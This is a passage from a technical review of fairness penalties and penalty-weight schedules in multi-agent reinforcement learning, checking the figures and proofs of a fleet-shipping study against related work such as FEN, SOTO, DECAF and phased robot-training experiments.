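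In Harvest, inequity aversion produced the most equal returns, so it would look like the best method by the Gini coefficient alone, but the agents earned little. In Coins, at least one run behind the Gini coefficient of 0.509 must have left an agent with a negative return, because the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5 for two agents with non-negative returns. That agent was presumably the green one, which lost 2 whenever the other agent took one of its many coins.

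It is also unclear how the method reaches equality in Coins. Kim and Sycara write that the green agent has to give up some of its reward, but they prove that a small enough update never lowers the return of the agent that makes it. Both statements can be true if the other agent's learning reduces the green agent's return, or if the green agent never builds up a large lead. All the runs began with untrained agents, so they do not show whether the method could undo an unequal division that a team had already learned.

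## The study that claims a schedule prevents early collapse

Alqithami designed EcoFair-CH-MARL to run a fleet of cargo ships under an emissions cap without making smaller shipping lines pay more than their share of the costs. The simulation has 16 ports and 50 ships with different hulls and engines. Storms slow the ships down, machinery sometimes fails, and ships queue when a port has no free berth. Each training run lasted 1,200 episodes of 50 one-hour steps, so an episode covers about two days. The plan was to average three runs with different random seeds.

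### How the fleet learns

A high-level policy periodically gives the vessels routes, arrival windows and emissions budgets. A low-level policy then decides every hour how fast each vessel sails and whether it requests a berth or a crane. At each step, vessel i learns from

rᵢ − λ × fleet emissions − port penalties − β × inequality

Here rᵢ is the vessel's own reward, which mainly reflects its fuel and time costs, and λ is a price on emissions. The port penalties apply when vessels exceed a port's capacity. Inequality is either the Gini coefficient of the vessels' costs so far in the episode or 1 minus the min–max ratio of those costs. The penalty also covers temporary differences, such as those between a vessel at sea and a vessel in port over two days, even if their costs would even out over a month.

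The emissions price follows dual ascent, so it can fall as well as rise. For β, Alqithami gives both a linear ramp and the one-way rule, under which β can rise but not fall. The written-out training algorithm uses the one-way rule, starting β at 0 and carrying it over from each episode to the next.

The schedule's stated purpose is to avoid early collapse, which is a plausible danger here for the same reason as with the parcel robots' first delivery. Suppose that untrained vessels mostly wait in port and each has a cost of 1. When one of them sails, its cost rises to 2 and the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to just 0.019. But the software subtracts the penalty from each of the 50 vessels' rewards, so the fleet loses 0.96β in total at that step. A schedule keeps that loss small until the vessels have learned to sail.

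Because the shares here are costs, trivial equalisation can also take a form that the parcel robots didn't have. The fleet can reduce the penalty by raising every vessel's costs, for example by sailing too fast or queuing needlessly. Two vessels with costs of 2 and 10 have a Gini coefficient of 0.33. If each wastes 20 more on fuel, their costs rise to 22 and 30, and the coefficient falls to 0.08.

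It is unknown how gradual the schedule was. Alqithami links to the code but does not state the maximum weight, the slope of the ramp, the step size, the inequality target, or which rule and measure produced the results. These settings strongly affect the schedule. For example, if the Gini coefficient is 0.3, the target 0.1 and the step size 0.01, the one-way rule adds 0.002 per step, and β reaches 2 after 20 of the 1,200 episodes. With a step size a hundred times smaller, β would reach only 1.2 by the end of training.

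The formula for the ramp is also ambiguous, because the paper elsewhere uses the same time symbol to count steps within an episode. If it means that here too, the ramp would restart with each two-day episode and leave the first hours almost free of penalty, as in Mbrice and Liu's network tests. But Alqithami describes a penalty that increases over training, which is probably the intended meaning.

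### The earlier version, with a constant weight

About a year earlier, *CH-MARL* (Alqithami, 2025) tested a smaller fleet with a constant fairness weight. The experiment used 8 ports, 5 vessels and a single PPO learner, and training again lasted 1,200 episodes of 50 steps.

| Run | Final reward | Final emissions |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no fairness penalty | −4.730 | 4.730 |
| Emissions cap | −4.734 | 4.734 |
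| Fairness penalty and storms | −11.409 | 4.100 |
| Cap, fairness penalty and storms | −11.378 | 4.072 |

In the first two runs, the reward is exactly minus the emissions. In the other two, it is about 7.3 lower, presumably because of the fairness penalty, which would then outweigh the emissions term. Alqithami gives 0.1 as the default fairness weight. With five vessels, the Gini coefficient is at most 0.8, so at that weight a Gini penalty could lower the reward by at most 4 over an episode. The runs must therefore have used a heavier weight or a different measure.

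These runs come closer to testing a constant weight than anything in the 2026 study. Alqithami reports that they all settled on stable policies. Emissions were 13 per cent lower with the fairness penalty and storms than without them, even though storms in the simulation make vessels burn more fuel. The fleet may have learned to sail more economically or may have done less, but we can't tell which without figures for cargo delivered or the Gini coefficient. Both runs with a fairness penalty also had storms, so the penalty's own effect is unknown.

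The emissions cap had no visible effect either. It was set at 800, while reported emissions were below 5. Even if that figure is per step, emissions over a 50-step episode would total only 237.

The 2025 report includes a proof that a fairness penalty keeps returns close together. The penalty subtracts β × (R_optimal − Rᵢ) from the return Rᵢ of each agent below the optimum. If R_optimal is a fixed number, the result is (1 + β)Rᵢ − βR_optimal. The same policy maximises this for every β, so the penalty would not change the allocation. It could change the allocation if R_optimal were the return of the best-performing agent, but the proof does not cover that case.

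### What the results show

The 2026 study compares EcoFair-CH-MARL with two earlier fairness methods, SOTO (Zimmer and colleagues) and FEN (Jiang and Lu). The PPO row below is the main version of EcoFair-CH-MARL. The MAPPO and QMIX rows use the same emissions and fairness terms with different learning algorithms. Returns are negative because they measure costs, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

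| Learner | Gini coefficient | Min–max ratio | Mean return | Return in last episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.124 ± 0.143 | 0.624 ± 0.433 | −989 ± 128 | −1,092 ± 167 |
| SOTO | 0.225 ± 0.126 | 0.320 ± 0.381 | −1,055 ± 93 | −1,116 ± 79 |
| FEN | 0.292 ± 0.000 | 0.476 ± 0.000 | −533 ± 0 | −538 ± 0 |
| MAPPO | 0.139 ± 0.000 | 0.639 ± 0.000 | −1,190 ± 0 | −1,190 ± 0 |
| QMIX | 0.000 | 1.000 | −1,623 ± 0 | −1,623 ± 0 |

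The comparison with SOTO is the best evidence in the author's favour. On average, the PPO fleets divided their costs more evenly than SOTO did and also had a higher return. If they had become equal only by performing badly, their return should have been lower.

With three runs per method, however, the difference could easily be due to chance. The Gini coefficients differ by 0.10, and the standard error of that difference is 0.11. If the spread between runs stayed the same, the difference would reach twice its standard error at about 15 runs of each method. SOTO also has no emissions budget, so even a reliable difference would not isolate the effect of the schedule.

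The PPO average also combines very different runs. A Gini coefficient can't be negative, so three runs with a mean of 0.124 and a standard deviation of 0.143 must include one with a coefficient of at least 0.28, which is worse than SOTO's average. By the same reasoning, one run had a min–max ratio of 0.15 or less, so its most expensive vessel cost more than six times as much as its cheapest. The other two runs were much more equal. They may have shared the work well or partly collapsed. Reporting each run's return alongside its Gini coefficient would help to distinguish these cases.

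PPO's return was lower in the last episode than on average over training, although learning normally raises it. A rising β could explain the drop if the reported returns include the fairness penalty. Otherwise, the fleets' costs went up. A single episode per run with random weather is weak evidence, and SOTO's return fell too. However, PPO's lead over SOTO shrank from 66 to 24.

The rows with zero spread probably describe one run each, because three separate runs of a simulation with random storms and breakdowns would not have the same return to three decimal places. For MAPPO and QMIX, the mean over training also equals the last episode's return to three decimals, as if the software had recorded only one episode, so these two rows can't show whether anything happened early or late in training.

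MAPPO's two fairness figures can't describe a single episode, however. For a given min–max ratio M, the highest possible Gini coefficient is

(1 − √M) / (1 + √M)

which occurs when every vessel pays either the lowest or the highest cost. With M = 0.639 the limit is 0.11, but the reported coefficient is 0.139. Averages over several different episodes could produce this pair, so the fairness figures and the returns may come from different records. FEN's coefficient of 0.292 also exceeds its limit, which is 0.18. FEN's division of costs must have varied a lot between episodes, or one of its figures is wrong.

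The study's abstract claims up to 15 per cent lower emissions and 12 per cent higher throughput. The result tables include no figures for either, and Alqithami explains that the emissions logs were missing from the data. The claimed 45 per cent improvement in fairness matches the fall in the Gini coefficient from 0.225 for SOTO to 0.124 for PPO.

### Perfect equality and the worst return

The QMIX fleet had perfectly equal costs and the worst return. Alqithami says this may be "degenerate behaviour" and suggests that QMIX can collapse to trivial solutions without further safeguards. But every learner had the same fairness term, so if QMIX collapsed to a trivial way of equalising costs, the schedule did not prevent it.

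The fairness penalty can't explain the low return, because it is zero when all costs are equal. The return of −1,623 must come from the vessels' costs, the emissions price or the port penalties. That would be consistent with a fleet in which every vessel wastes fuel or waits. The schedule might also have contributed, since QMIX may have learned from stored episodes with outdated penalties.

The perfect score may instead be a recording error. Fifty vessels with different engines, routes and weather are unlikely to have identical costs, even if they all behave badly in the same way. If the software divided QMIX's team reward equally among the vessels and recorded each share as a vessel's cost, the Gini coefficient would be 0 whatever the vessels did. Training QMIX again with β = 0 would help check this. If the costs were still perfectly equal, the schedule would not be the cause of the perfect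 score.

### The comparison that is missing

Alqithami claims that fleets would collapse without a schedule. Testing this requires training fleets with β held constant at the schedule's maximum from the first episode, with everything else unchanged. The paper reports no such run. The planned comparisons include a two-level learner with no fairness term or emissions cap, which would have shown how unequal the costs were without them, but it is missing from the result tables.

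Comparing the schedule only with a constant weight at the ceiling would not be enough, because that constant applies more penalty over the whole of training. If it did worse, the reason could be the total penalty and not its timing. Adding a second constant, equal to the schedule's average weight, would help to separate these two effects.

Ekpo and colleagues tested constant weights and argue that the exact values don't affect their main claim, because no constant weight guarantees that a fairness target will be met. The values do matter for a claim about collapse, since a heavy constant penalty may cause it when a light one would not.

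Alqithami varied the maximum weight and writes that a higher one "increases equity at a modest cost to return", but gives no numbers. That conclusion could depend on the range of weights tested. In Mbrice and Liu's network study, equality fell sharply only at the heaviest weight. If they had stopped at the second-heaviest, a heavier penalty would have looked fairer and also safer, since the standard deviation of Jain's index had fallen from 0.128 to 0.109.

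Varying the ceiling also doesn't test whether a gradual start helps. The closest evidence that it does is Alqithami's remark that overly aggressive schedules slow early convergence. A very steep ramp is nearly a constant weight, so the remark suggests that a heavy early penalty hinders learning, but not that it causes collapse.

### The fairness guarantee

Alqithami also offers a mathematical guarantee. If φ is the inequality measure and ζ the target, the total excess above the target over T steps is

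Σₜ max(φₜ − ζ, 0) = O(√T)

The right-hand side means that the total grows no faster than a constant times √T, so the average excess per step shrinks as T grows. In the study, T is the episode length, which is 50. If the constant were 1, the bound would allow an average excess of 0.14 over an episode, more than PPO's entire Gini coefficient. Over all 60,000 training steps, it would allow only 0.004. However, the constant is not specified in the statement of the bound.

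The guarantee assumes bounded costs and a Lipschitz measure, meaning one that changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in costs. The Gini coefficient does not meet this condition when costs are near zero. It is 0.98 if one vessel out of 50 has a cost of 0.001 and the others have none, but 0 if all 50 have a cost of 0.001. Costs start from zero in every episode, so the assumption holds only if the fleet's average cost immediately rises above some minimum, for instance because waiting also burns fuel.

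The proof is a sketch based on a result from online convex optimisation. An earlier step in the same theory assumes that the constraint is convex and that the set of policies is too, meaning that a blend of two allowed policies is also allowed. Neural networks don't generally satisfy these assumptions, because averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a single learner with a sufficiently general class of policies, solving a constrained problem through penalty weights gives the same optimal value as solving it directly. The difference between the two values, called the duality gap, is therefore zero. Alqithami cites this kind of result in support of dual methods.

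Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) prove that it does not carry over to teams whose members choose independently (*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In a simple example, two vessels share a berth that is used only if exactly one of them requests it, and each must get it at least 20 per cent of the time. If a harbour master tosses a coin to decide which vessel to send, the berth is always in use and each vessel gets it half the time. If each vessel decides at random on its own, sometimes both request the berth and sometimes neither does, so they can keep it in use at most 51 per cent of the time while meeting the 20 per cent minimum.

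Dual ascent doesn't find that policy. For any weights on the two vessels' targets, the highest-scoring policy has one vessel always request the berth and the other never request it. Changing the weights can change which vessel is favoured, but none of these policies meets both targets. The duality gap is 0.49, the difference between full use and 51 per cent.

Chen and colleagues show how a duality gap weakens the usual guarantee. Their bound on violations shrinks as training continues, but never below twice that gap. They also construct a task in which the dual method always produces policies that break the constraint. In another task, it does better than a method that uses no dual weights.

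EcoFair-CH-MARL may avoid some of this difficulty because its high-level policy sends instructions to the vessels and could fill the harbour master's role, but the proof would have to show that it does. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves a zero duality gap for cooperative teams, but only when the set of policies is required to be convex.

Even with a zero duality gap, the best penalty weight may not identify the right policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. In the earlier two-agent choice between returns of (10, 2) and (6, 5), with a penalty on the difference between the returns, the two allocations score the same at β = 1/7. If the target is an average difference of 4, the team should choose (10, 2) in three runs out of seven, but the weight does not determine that proportion.

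### A weight that never falls

The guarantee assumes that β follows "projected ascent on the fairness constraint", which normally means dual ascent, but the EcoFair-CH-MARL algorithm updates β with the one-way rule.

Counting only violations and ignoring shortfalls is not a mistake in itself. *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (2018) and *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) both do this and prove limits on the total violation. However, their proofs cover only convex problems and their own update rules. The 2018 method, for example, sets the weight from the current violation instead of adding up past ones.

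Counting only violations also breaks Slater's condition, which many stronger results need. The condition requires some policy that meets the target with room to spare, but a measure that counts only violations can't fall below zero, so no policy has room to spare. According to the 2021 analysis, this rules out the standard way to prove a violation bound that stays constant however long learning lasts. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the maximum weight is inversely proportional to the spare room, so with no room it would have to be infinite.

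Another problem is that EcoFair-CH-MARL leaves β unchanged when the Gini coefficient is below the target, but still applies the penalty. Suppose the target is 0.2, β has reached 2, and the Gini coefficient is 0.1. A penalty that counted only violations would be zero, but each vessel still loses 0.2 per step, so the fleet remains under pressure to become more equal than the designer asked. The algorithm handles port capacity more consistently, since both the update and the penalty count only the excess.

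Alqithami adds that a large enough maximum weight will bring inequality within the target. But a fleet in which every vessel wastes the same amount of fuel also meets the target, and raising the maximum weight makes that outcome more attractive relative to a productive but unequal one. The guarantee limits inequality but sets no minimum return, so the QMIX run, taken at face value, satisfies it perfectly.

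## Learning the task before learning to share

Raising β gradually is one way to let agents learn a task before they learn to share it. A designer can also use separate policies for earning and sharing, estimate task reward and fairness separately, or add fairness after training. Some studies of these alternatives test a version without the staging, which Alqithami's shipping study does not. The most direct comparisons for phased penalties come from studies of single robots.

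### Separate policies for earning and sharing

In FEN, Jiang and Lu's method, each agent has four policies and a controller that picks one of them every 25 or 50 steps, depending on the task. One policy learns only from the agent's own task reward. Each of the other three never receives that reward and instead learns to act as randomly as possible while visiting situations in which the controller would probably choose it, so the three behave differently from one another. In the ghost game, these three policies took the agent to different corners of the field, away from the ghosts, which left more ghosts for other agents.

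The controller learns from what Jiang and Lu call the fair-efficient reward:

(μ/c) / (ε + |x/μ − 1|)

Here x is the agent's average reward per step so far, μ is the team's average, c is the largest reward available in one step, and ε is 0.1. An agent loses reward for being above the team's average as well as for being below it.

A team that does almost nothing gets a reward close to zero, so its first success does not lower the reward, whereas it can under a subtracted penalty. When one of four robots delivers the first parcel, the shares become 1, 0, 0 and 0. If we leave out c, the reward rises from 0 to 0.08 for the robot that delivered and to 0.23 for the other three.

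Levelling down is still possible. With two agents, (10, 2) scores 7.8, (6, 5) scores 28.8 and (2, 2) scores 20. Agents at (10, 2) that haven't discovered (6, 5) therefore score higher by dropping to (2, 2). Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies under this reward are Pareto efficient, but they assume that agents can divide the resource in any proportion over time, which rules out this case.

To test whether the separate policies help, Jiang and Lu also trained a single policy per agent directly on the fair-efficient reward. The table gives the results for the ghost game.

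| Method | Total ghosts | Lowest-earning agent | Highest-earning agent | Coefficient of variation | Episodes to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested agents | 791 | 1 | 202 | 0.86 | 100 |
| FEN | 830 | 79 | 94 | 0.06 | 300 |
| Fair-efficient reward, single policy | 251 | 23 | 26 | 0.06 | 6,000 |

The single policy divided the ghosts as evenly as FEN did, but it caught less than a third as many and took 20 times as long to learn. Its highest-earning agent caught far fewer ghosts than FEN's lowest-earning one. It still caught more than agents that moved at random, which caught only 84, so it had not fully collapsed. FEN also did better in the other two tasks. In the scheduling task, the resource was in use 57 per cent of the time with a single policy and 90 per cent with FEN. In a game where five agents collect gems to make parts of a product, the single policy finished 15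 products and FEN finished 48.

FEN trains all its policies at the same time, so it doesn't learn the task before fairness, but it does keep the fairness signal out of the policy that learns the task. Removing the separate policies also removes the controller's slower pace and the three alternatives to earning, so this comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. When Jiang and Lu replaced the three alternatives with random behaviour after training, the team still caught 834 ghosts with a coefficient of variation of 0.08, although the lowest-earning agent fell from 79 to 66. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a policy devoted to the task and a controller that switches away from it at the right times.

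### A collapse after the task was learned

Zimmer and colleagues tried having FEN learn the task before fairness. They used a simulated grid of nine intersections. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one intersection, and fairness means similar waiting times across the grid. FEN failed to learn this task, so they trained its self-interested policy alone for 400 episodes, then froze it and let the controller take over. The agents did about as well as purely self-interested ones during those 400 episodes, but performance collapsed once the controller began switching between policies.

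The frozen policy still contained everything the agents had learned about traffic, so the controllers must have been choosing it less and less. Zimmer and colleagues think that several agents chose a bad policy at once, which lowered the team's average. The agents still using the good policy were then too far above the average and could reduce the difference by choosing a bad policy too. This continued until the average could fall no further. Zimmer and colleagues saw the same pattern in several tasks.

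This is the levelling down that the fair-efficient reward allows, and here it began after the team had learned its task. Learning the task first can't prevent a collapse that the later objective rewards. Traffic may be an especially bad case, because waiting times count as negative rewards. If the team's average is −5, Jiang and Lu's formula gives −50 to an agent at the average and −4.5 to an agent at −10, so it favours inequality. This could explain part of the failure, unless Zimmer and colleagues shifted the rewards to make them positive.

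### SOTO's two networks

Zimmer and colleagues' method, SOTO, gives each agent two policy networks. The self-oriented network learns to maximise the agent's own return. The team-oriented network learns to maximise a welfare function, and its inputs include the self-oriented network's action probabilities and the estimated returns of neighbouring agents. An agent that has fallen behind can therefore copy the self-oriented network's action probabilities.

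During training, chance decides which network controls the agent. The probability that the self-oriented network is in control is

p = max(1 − 2e/E, 0)

where e is the current episode and E is the total number of episodes. It starts at 1, falls to 0.5 a quarter of the way through training and reaches 0 at the halfway point. Each agent draws separately at the start of an episode and again after every batch of experience, and only the network that was in control has its policy updated. Over the full run, the self-oriented network is in control for about a quarter of the batches. After the halfway point, it stops learning and only makes proposals.

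This is a schedule, but it avoids one problem of a rising penalty weight. Each network has its own value estimates and a fixed objective, so changing p never changes the reward that either network learns to predict. The other agents' mix of behaviour does change, as in any team that is still learning.

In the ghost game, SOTO earned more in total and divided it more evenly than a single network trained on the same welfare function. Zimmer and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

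- They replaced the self-oriented network with an untrained one. Results were clearly worse, so the extra inputs alone do not explain SOTO's advantage.
- They trained the self-oriented network completely before starting on the team-oriented one. This needed more data than the gradual handover.
- They trained a single network first on its own return and then increasingly on welfare, following the same schedule. It kept up with SOTO early on, but lost ground as the welfare updates took over.

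The single network in the last test is the closest of these to an agent trained with a ramped fairness term. Although its objective shifted gradually from earning to sharing, it apparently forgot how to earn, whereas keeping that skill in a separate network preserved it. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the loss to the welfare updates, which combine every agent's results and so give each agent a noisy signal about its own behaviour. The test used only one game and a welfare function instead of a penalty, so a ramped penalty might do better.

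SOTO had no such advantage on the scheduling task. The next table compares SOTO with a single network trained only on welfare. During training, agents exchange information with the whole team in the first four rows, and only with agents one cell away in the next four.

| Communication | Method | Share of time in use | Lowest-earning agent | Highest-earning agent | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
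| Whole team | Single network, generalised Gini | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Whole team | SOTO, generalised Gini | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Whole team | Single network, α-fairness | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Whole team | SOTO, α-fairness | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Neighbours | Single network, generalised Gini | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| Neighbours | SOTO, generalised Gini | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
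| Neighbours | Single network, α-fairness | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.36 |
| Neighbours | SOTO, α-fairness | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| None | Self-interested agents | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.64 |

When agents could communicate across the whole team, the single network did as well as SOTO, and it learned welfare from the first episode without collapsing. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that their two networks are unnecessary in simple tasks. When agents could communicate only with neighbours, SOTO with α-fairness learned to use the resource but hardly learned to share it, and ended up almost as unequal as the self-interested agents. Learning the task first carries the opposite risk to early collapse, because an agent that has mastered the task may keep what it has, especially if it receives little communication from agents that get nothing.

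### Learning fairness jointly, separately or second

DECAF, from Kumar and Yeoh, allows a cleaner comparison, because its three versions differ mainly in how they learn their estimates. In all three, agents score their possible actions by

(1 − β) × utility + β × fairness

and a central program assigns the actions. Utility is the agent's expected task reward, and fairness is its expected effect on the variance of what the agents have earned. The joint version trains one network to predict the weighted sum. The split version trains two networks side by side. The fairness-only version starts with a utility network that Kumar and Yeoh had already trained with β = 0, keeps it fixed, and trains a second network for fairness. It therefore learns the task first and fairness second.

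Kumar and Yeoh trained models at many values of β for each version. The table shows those that scored highest on 0.1 × total − 0.9 × variance. Matthew is their version of the ghost game, Plant is the manufacturing game, and Handover is the simplified job task in which each change of worker wastes a step.

| Task | Version | Total | Lowest-earning agent | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Joint | 88.4 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
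| Job | Split | 88.6 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Job | Fairness-only | 61.7 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Handover | Joint | 96.3 | 21.8 | 4.4 |
| Handover | Split | 95.8 | 22.2 | 2.5 |
| Handover | Fairness-only | 96.0 | 22.7 | 1.5 |
| Plant | Joint | 101.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
| Plant | Split | 99.4 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Plant | Fairness-only | 94.9 | 15.7 | 5.0 |
| Matthew | Joint | 140.0 | 3.6 | 27.0 |
| Matthew | Split | 108.1 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
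| Matthew | Fairness-only | 85.5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

Learning the task first did not help much. It gave the best division in Handover with almost no loss of total reward, but in Matthew it did worse than the split version on all three measures. In Job, it reduced the variance but lost 27 points of total reward and left the lowest-earning agent with less. The selection rule still ranks it first in Job because it weights variance nine times as heavily as total reward.

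Kumar and Yeoh attribute this to the fixed utility network having learned from a team that ignored fairness. A heavy fairness weight leads the agents into situations that such a team rarely reached, where the network predicts poorly. In the split version, the utility network keeps learning as behaviour changes. A ramped penalty has the same advantage, because the agents keep learning about the task while the weight rises.

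The joint version keeps β constant from the first episode, and none of the joint models in the table collapsed, which matters for the claim about early collapse. But all three versions start each episode with random fictitious earnings, which weaken the trap around zero. DECAF therefore shows that a constant weight can work when something else protects the agents' first successes.

With the split version, a designer can also change β after training. Three models trained at well-spaced weights were enough to reproduce nearly the full range of trade-offs in Matthew. If the weight can change without retraining, designers have less need to find a good schedule for raising it.

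### Fairness added after training

A designer can also leave fairness out until the task policy is finished. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a single agent that serves several objectives. They freeze a policy trained on total reward and train a separate network, called QFair, on recordings of that policy with a little random exploration. QFair estimates how much each action would add to a generalised Gini function, given what every objective has received so far. When the agent acts, the program adjusts the frozen policy's probabilities:

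new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × fairness score)

Suppose the frozen policy chooses action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, and their fairness scores are −1 and +1. With λ = 2, the probability of B rises to 86 per cent. If the frozen policy chose B only once in a thousand times, the same adjustment would raise its probability to 5 per cent. The method can make fair behaviour more frequent if the policy already shows it occasionally, but it has trouble producing behaviour that training nearly eliminated.

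This may be why it achieved so little in Harvest-Regrow, where an agent gathers four crops that differ in value and regrowth. The policies trained with PPO compare as follows.

| Training | Total | Least-gathered crop | Most-gathered crop | Reported coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward only | 700 | 0.01 | 700 | 1.00 |
| Total reward, fairness added afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 724 | 0.88 |
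| Welfare function from the start | 483 | 52 | 203 | 0.28 |

(The coefficient appears to be on a scale where 1 is the maximum. On the usual scale, gathering only one of four crops gives 1.73.)

Adding fairness afterwards raised total reward by 15 per cent and slightly reduced inequality, but the agent still gathered almost nothing of one crop. The size of the increase suggests that the original policy had stopped improving too early, since a fairness adjustment should not otherwise raise total reward that much. Training on welfare from the start made the harvest much more even but greatly reduced total reward. With another learning algorithm, A2C, however, welfare training left the agent gathering a single crop, with a coefficient of 1.00. In a second task, which balances populations of sea otters and abalone, adding fairness afterwards produced the most even results.

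*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) applies the idea to teams with a method called GIFF, which needs no further training. GIFF takes each agent's existing estimate of an action's value and calculates how much the team's fairness would change if that agent received that value and everyone else stayed the same. A correction then compares this change with the average change if another agent took the action instead. A second weight, δ, sets the strength of the correction.

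The correction is essential with welfare functions. Suppose two agents have earned 10 and 2, and holding a job is worth 1. With α-fairness at α = 1, the gain from holding the job is log(11/10) = 0.10 for the richer agent and log(3/2) = 0.41 for the poorer one. Because both gains are positive, the richer agent would never leave the job, even with all the weight on fairness. The correction lowers the richer agent's score for holding the job by 0.31δ, so leaving becomes better once δ exceeds about 0.31.

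Kumar and Yeoh tested GIFF on the task where handovers reduce the total reward. The best fair solution earns about 96 in total, and swapping constantly earns 50. They tried different values of β and δ and found settings that came close to the best solution. When both weights were high with a generalised Gini function, the excessive weight on fairness led the agents to swap constantly and lose nearly half the reward.

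GIFF can still produce idleness. Suppose two robots have earned nothing, each could earn 1, and fairness is the negative of the variance. GIFF evaluates each robot as if the other stood still, so it calculates that each one's work would raise the variance by 0.25, even though the variance would stay at zero if both worked. Working scores (1 − β) − 0.25β and idling scores 0, so both robots idle once β exceeds 0.8. But their value estimates remain intact, and they resume work as soon as the designer lowers β below 0.8. A team that learned under such a penalty might not have learned how to do the work.

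GIFF also worked in a ridesharing simulation with 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan. At heavy fairness weights, one variant of a competing method made drivers' trips less equal than with no fairness term, while GIFF kept reducing the inequality.

### Robots that learn to stand still

A single robot can fall into much the same trap as an idle team. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training a four-legged robot to walk at a commanded speed, with penalties for undesirable ways of moving. Standing still avoids several of the penalties, and the robot could learn to do just that. The training reward is therefore

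speed reward − k × penalties

where k starts at 0 and rises slowly to 1. This follows a technique that Hwangbo and colleagues used for legged robots. It has the same form as a ramped fairness penalty, with standing still in place of trivial equalisation.

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, compared a phased penalty with a constant one. Their robots learned from the task reward alone until the policy fitted its own value estimates well, then switched to the full reward in one step. The tasks were simulated movements with a penalty for large actions, and a mobile robot task that also required keeping to a speed and a path. Phasing helped more as the penalty became heavier. In the finger spin task, robots trained with the constant penalty learned only to avoid it. Phasing made less difference in easy tasks and in tasks the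 robots could not learn anyway.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They used the reward

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

The constant version kept w at its target throughout. The phased version started w at 0 and moved it to the target once task performance levelled off. Both used the same two learning algorithms and three runs per setting.

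| Tasks | Measure | Constant | Phased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 movement tasks, w = 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| 12 movement tasks, w = 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Mobile robot, w from 0.25 to 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| 4 manipulation tasks, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| 4 manipulation tasks, w = 0.25 | Full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |

The shipping study lacked this comparison, in which phasing performed better. In the manipulation tasks, a constant penalty weight of just 0.25 severely reduced the robots' success rate. At higher weights, the phased robots also succeeded less often, but still more often than those trained with a constant weight.

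The robots trained in phases did more of the task but moved less smoothly. The two rewards count equally in the movement tasks, so the averages imply that the behaviour reward fell from 0.855 to 0.786. In a team, the equivalent would be a higher return, divided less equally.

Phasing also lowered the task reward in the finger-turn-easy task, and with one of the two algorithms it slightly lowered the mobile robot's full reward. Freitag and colleagues report that the full reward fell mostly in tasks where robots earned little task reward and made up for it by collecting the behaviour reward.

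It is less clear how the change between phases should happen. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt changes to a reward can destabilise the targets for value estimates. The 2024 study by Freitag and colleagues nevertheless got its results with an abrupt switch. Their 2024 and 2026 studies also differ on the importance of old experience. In 2024, deleting the stored experience at the switch made little difference, while resetting the networks removed most of the benefit. In 2026, reusing stored experience was critical for stable training. The 2024 method stores both the task reward and the full reward for each step and switches from one to the other. The 2026 method stores the task and behaviour rewards separately and recombines them with the current weight. Both methods avoid the outdated penalties that could affect QMIX.

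### From one robot to a team

The robot experiments support the basic reasoning behind a schedule. If a learner can satisfy a penalty by doing nothing, it may never discover the task, and leaving the penalty out at first can prevent this. Results from the second phase, when the penalty is added, are less likely to carry over to fairness penalties because they depend on what the penalty measures.

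A motion penalty depends on what one robot does, so a robot that moves more gently can detect the lower penalty in its own experience. A robot in a team gets no such clear signal about inequality, because inequality depends on what every robot does. A robot that has learned to walk can also smooth its steps gradually while it keeps walking, whereas sharing a job can require a complete handover.

Learning the task first may also mean that only some agents learn it. If one agent holds the resource throughout the first phase, the others get no practice using it. Jiang and Lu reduced this problem in the scheduling task and the ghost game by having all agents share one network, so what one agent learned was available to the rest. Zimmer and colleagues trained a separate network for each agent in SOTO, which may have contributed to the highly unequal results when agents could communicate only with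 neighbours.

The rule for ending the first phase would also need to change. Freitag and colleagues' 2026 method waits until task reward has stopped rising and is at least 1.5 times a random policy's reward. The second condition would be useless for the shipping fleets, whose returns are negative. If a random fleet's return is −1,000, the threshold is −1,500, and an untrained fleet already exceeds it. Even with positive rewards, the team's total can level off while some agents still can't do the task. The rule would need to check each agent separately, for instance by requiring that every robot get a turn at the job before the penalty begins.

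## Equity gained and return lost, study by study

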